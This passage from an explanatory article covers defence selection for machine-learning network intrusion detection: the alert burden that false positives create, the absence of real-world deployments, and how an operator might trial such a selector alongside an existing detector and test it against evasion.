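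An operator could reduce this work by grouping alerts from the same machine or raising the threshold, though a higher threshold would miss more attacks. Even the 1.3% false-positive rate that Viegas and colleagues achieved on new services would mean 13,000 false alarms a day on this network. Without false-positive rates for DYNAMITE or SAGE, an operator cannot tell whether either system would produce more alerts or fewer.

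### Has anyone deployed it?

Nobody appears to have reported using defence selection for intrusion detection on a real network. Viegas and colleagues write that machine-learning detectors of any kind rarely reach production networks.

An operator could test a selector by running it beside the existing detector for several months and recording its choices without acting on them. This would measure its false alarms on ordinary traffic and show whether its choices get worse as the traffic changes. It would reveal less about evasion, because few real attackers may attempt it during the trial and the successful ones might go unnoticed. To test evasion, the operator would also have to send altered attack traffic through the network, which would show whether such traffic can be sent in practice.
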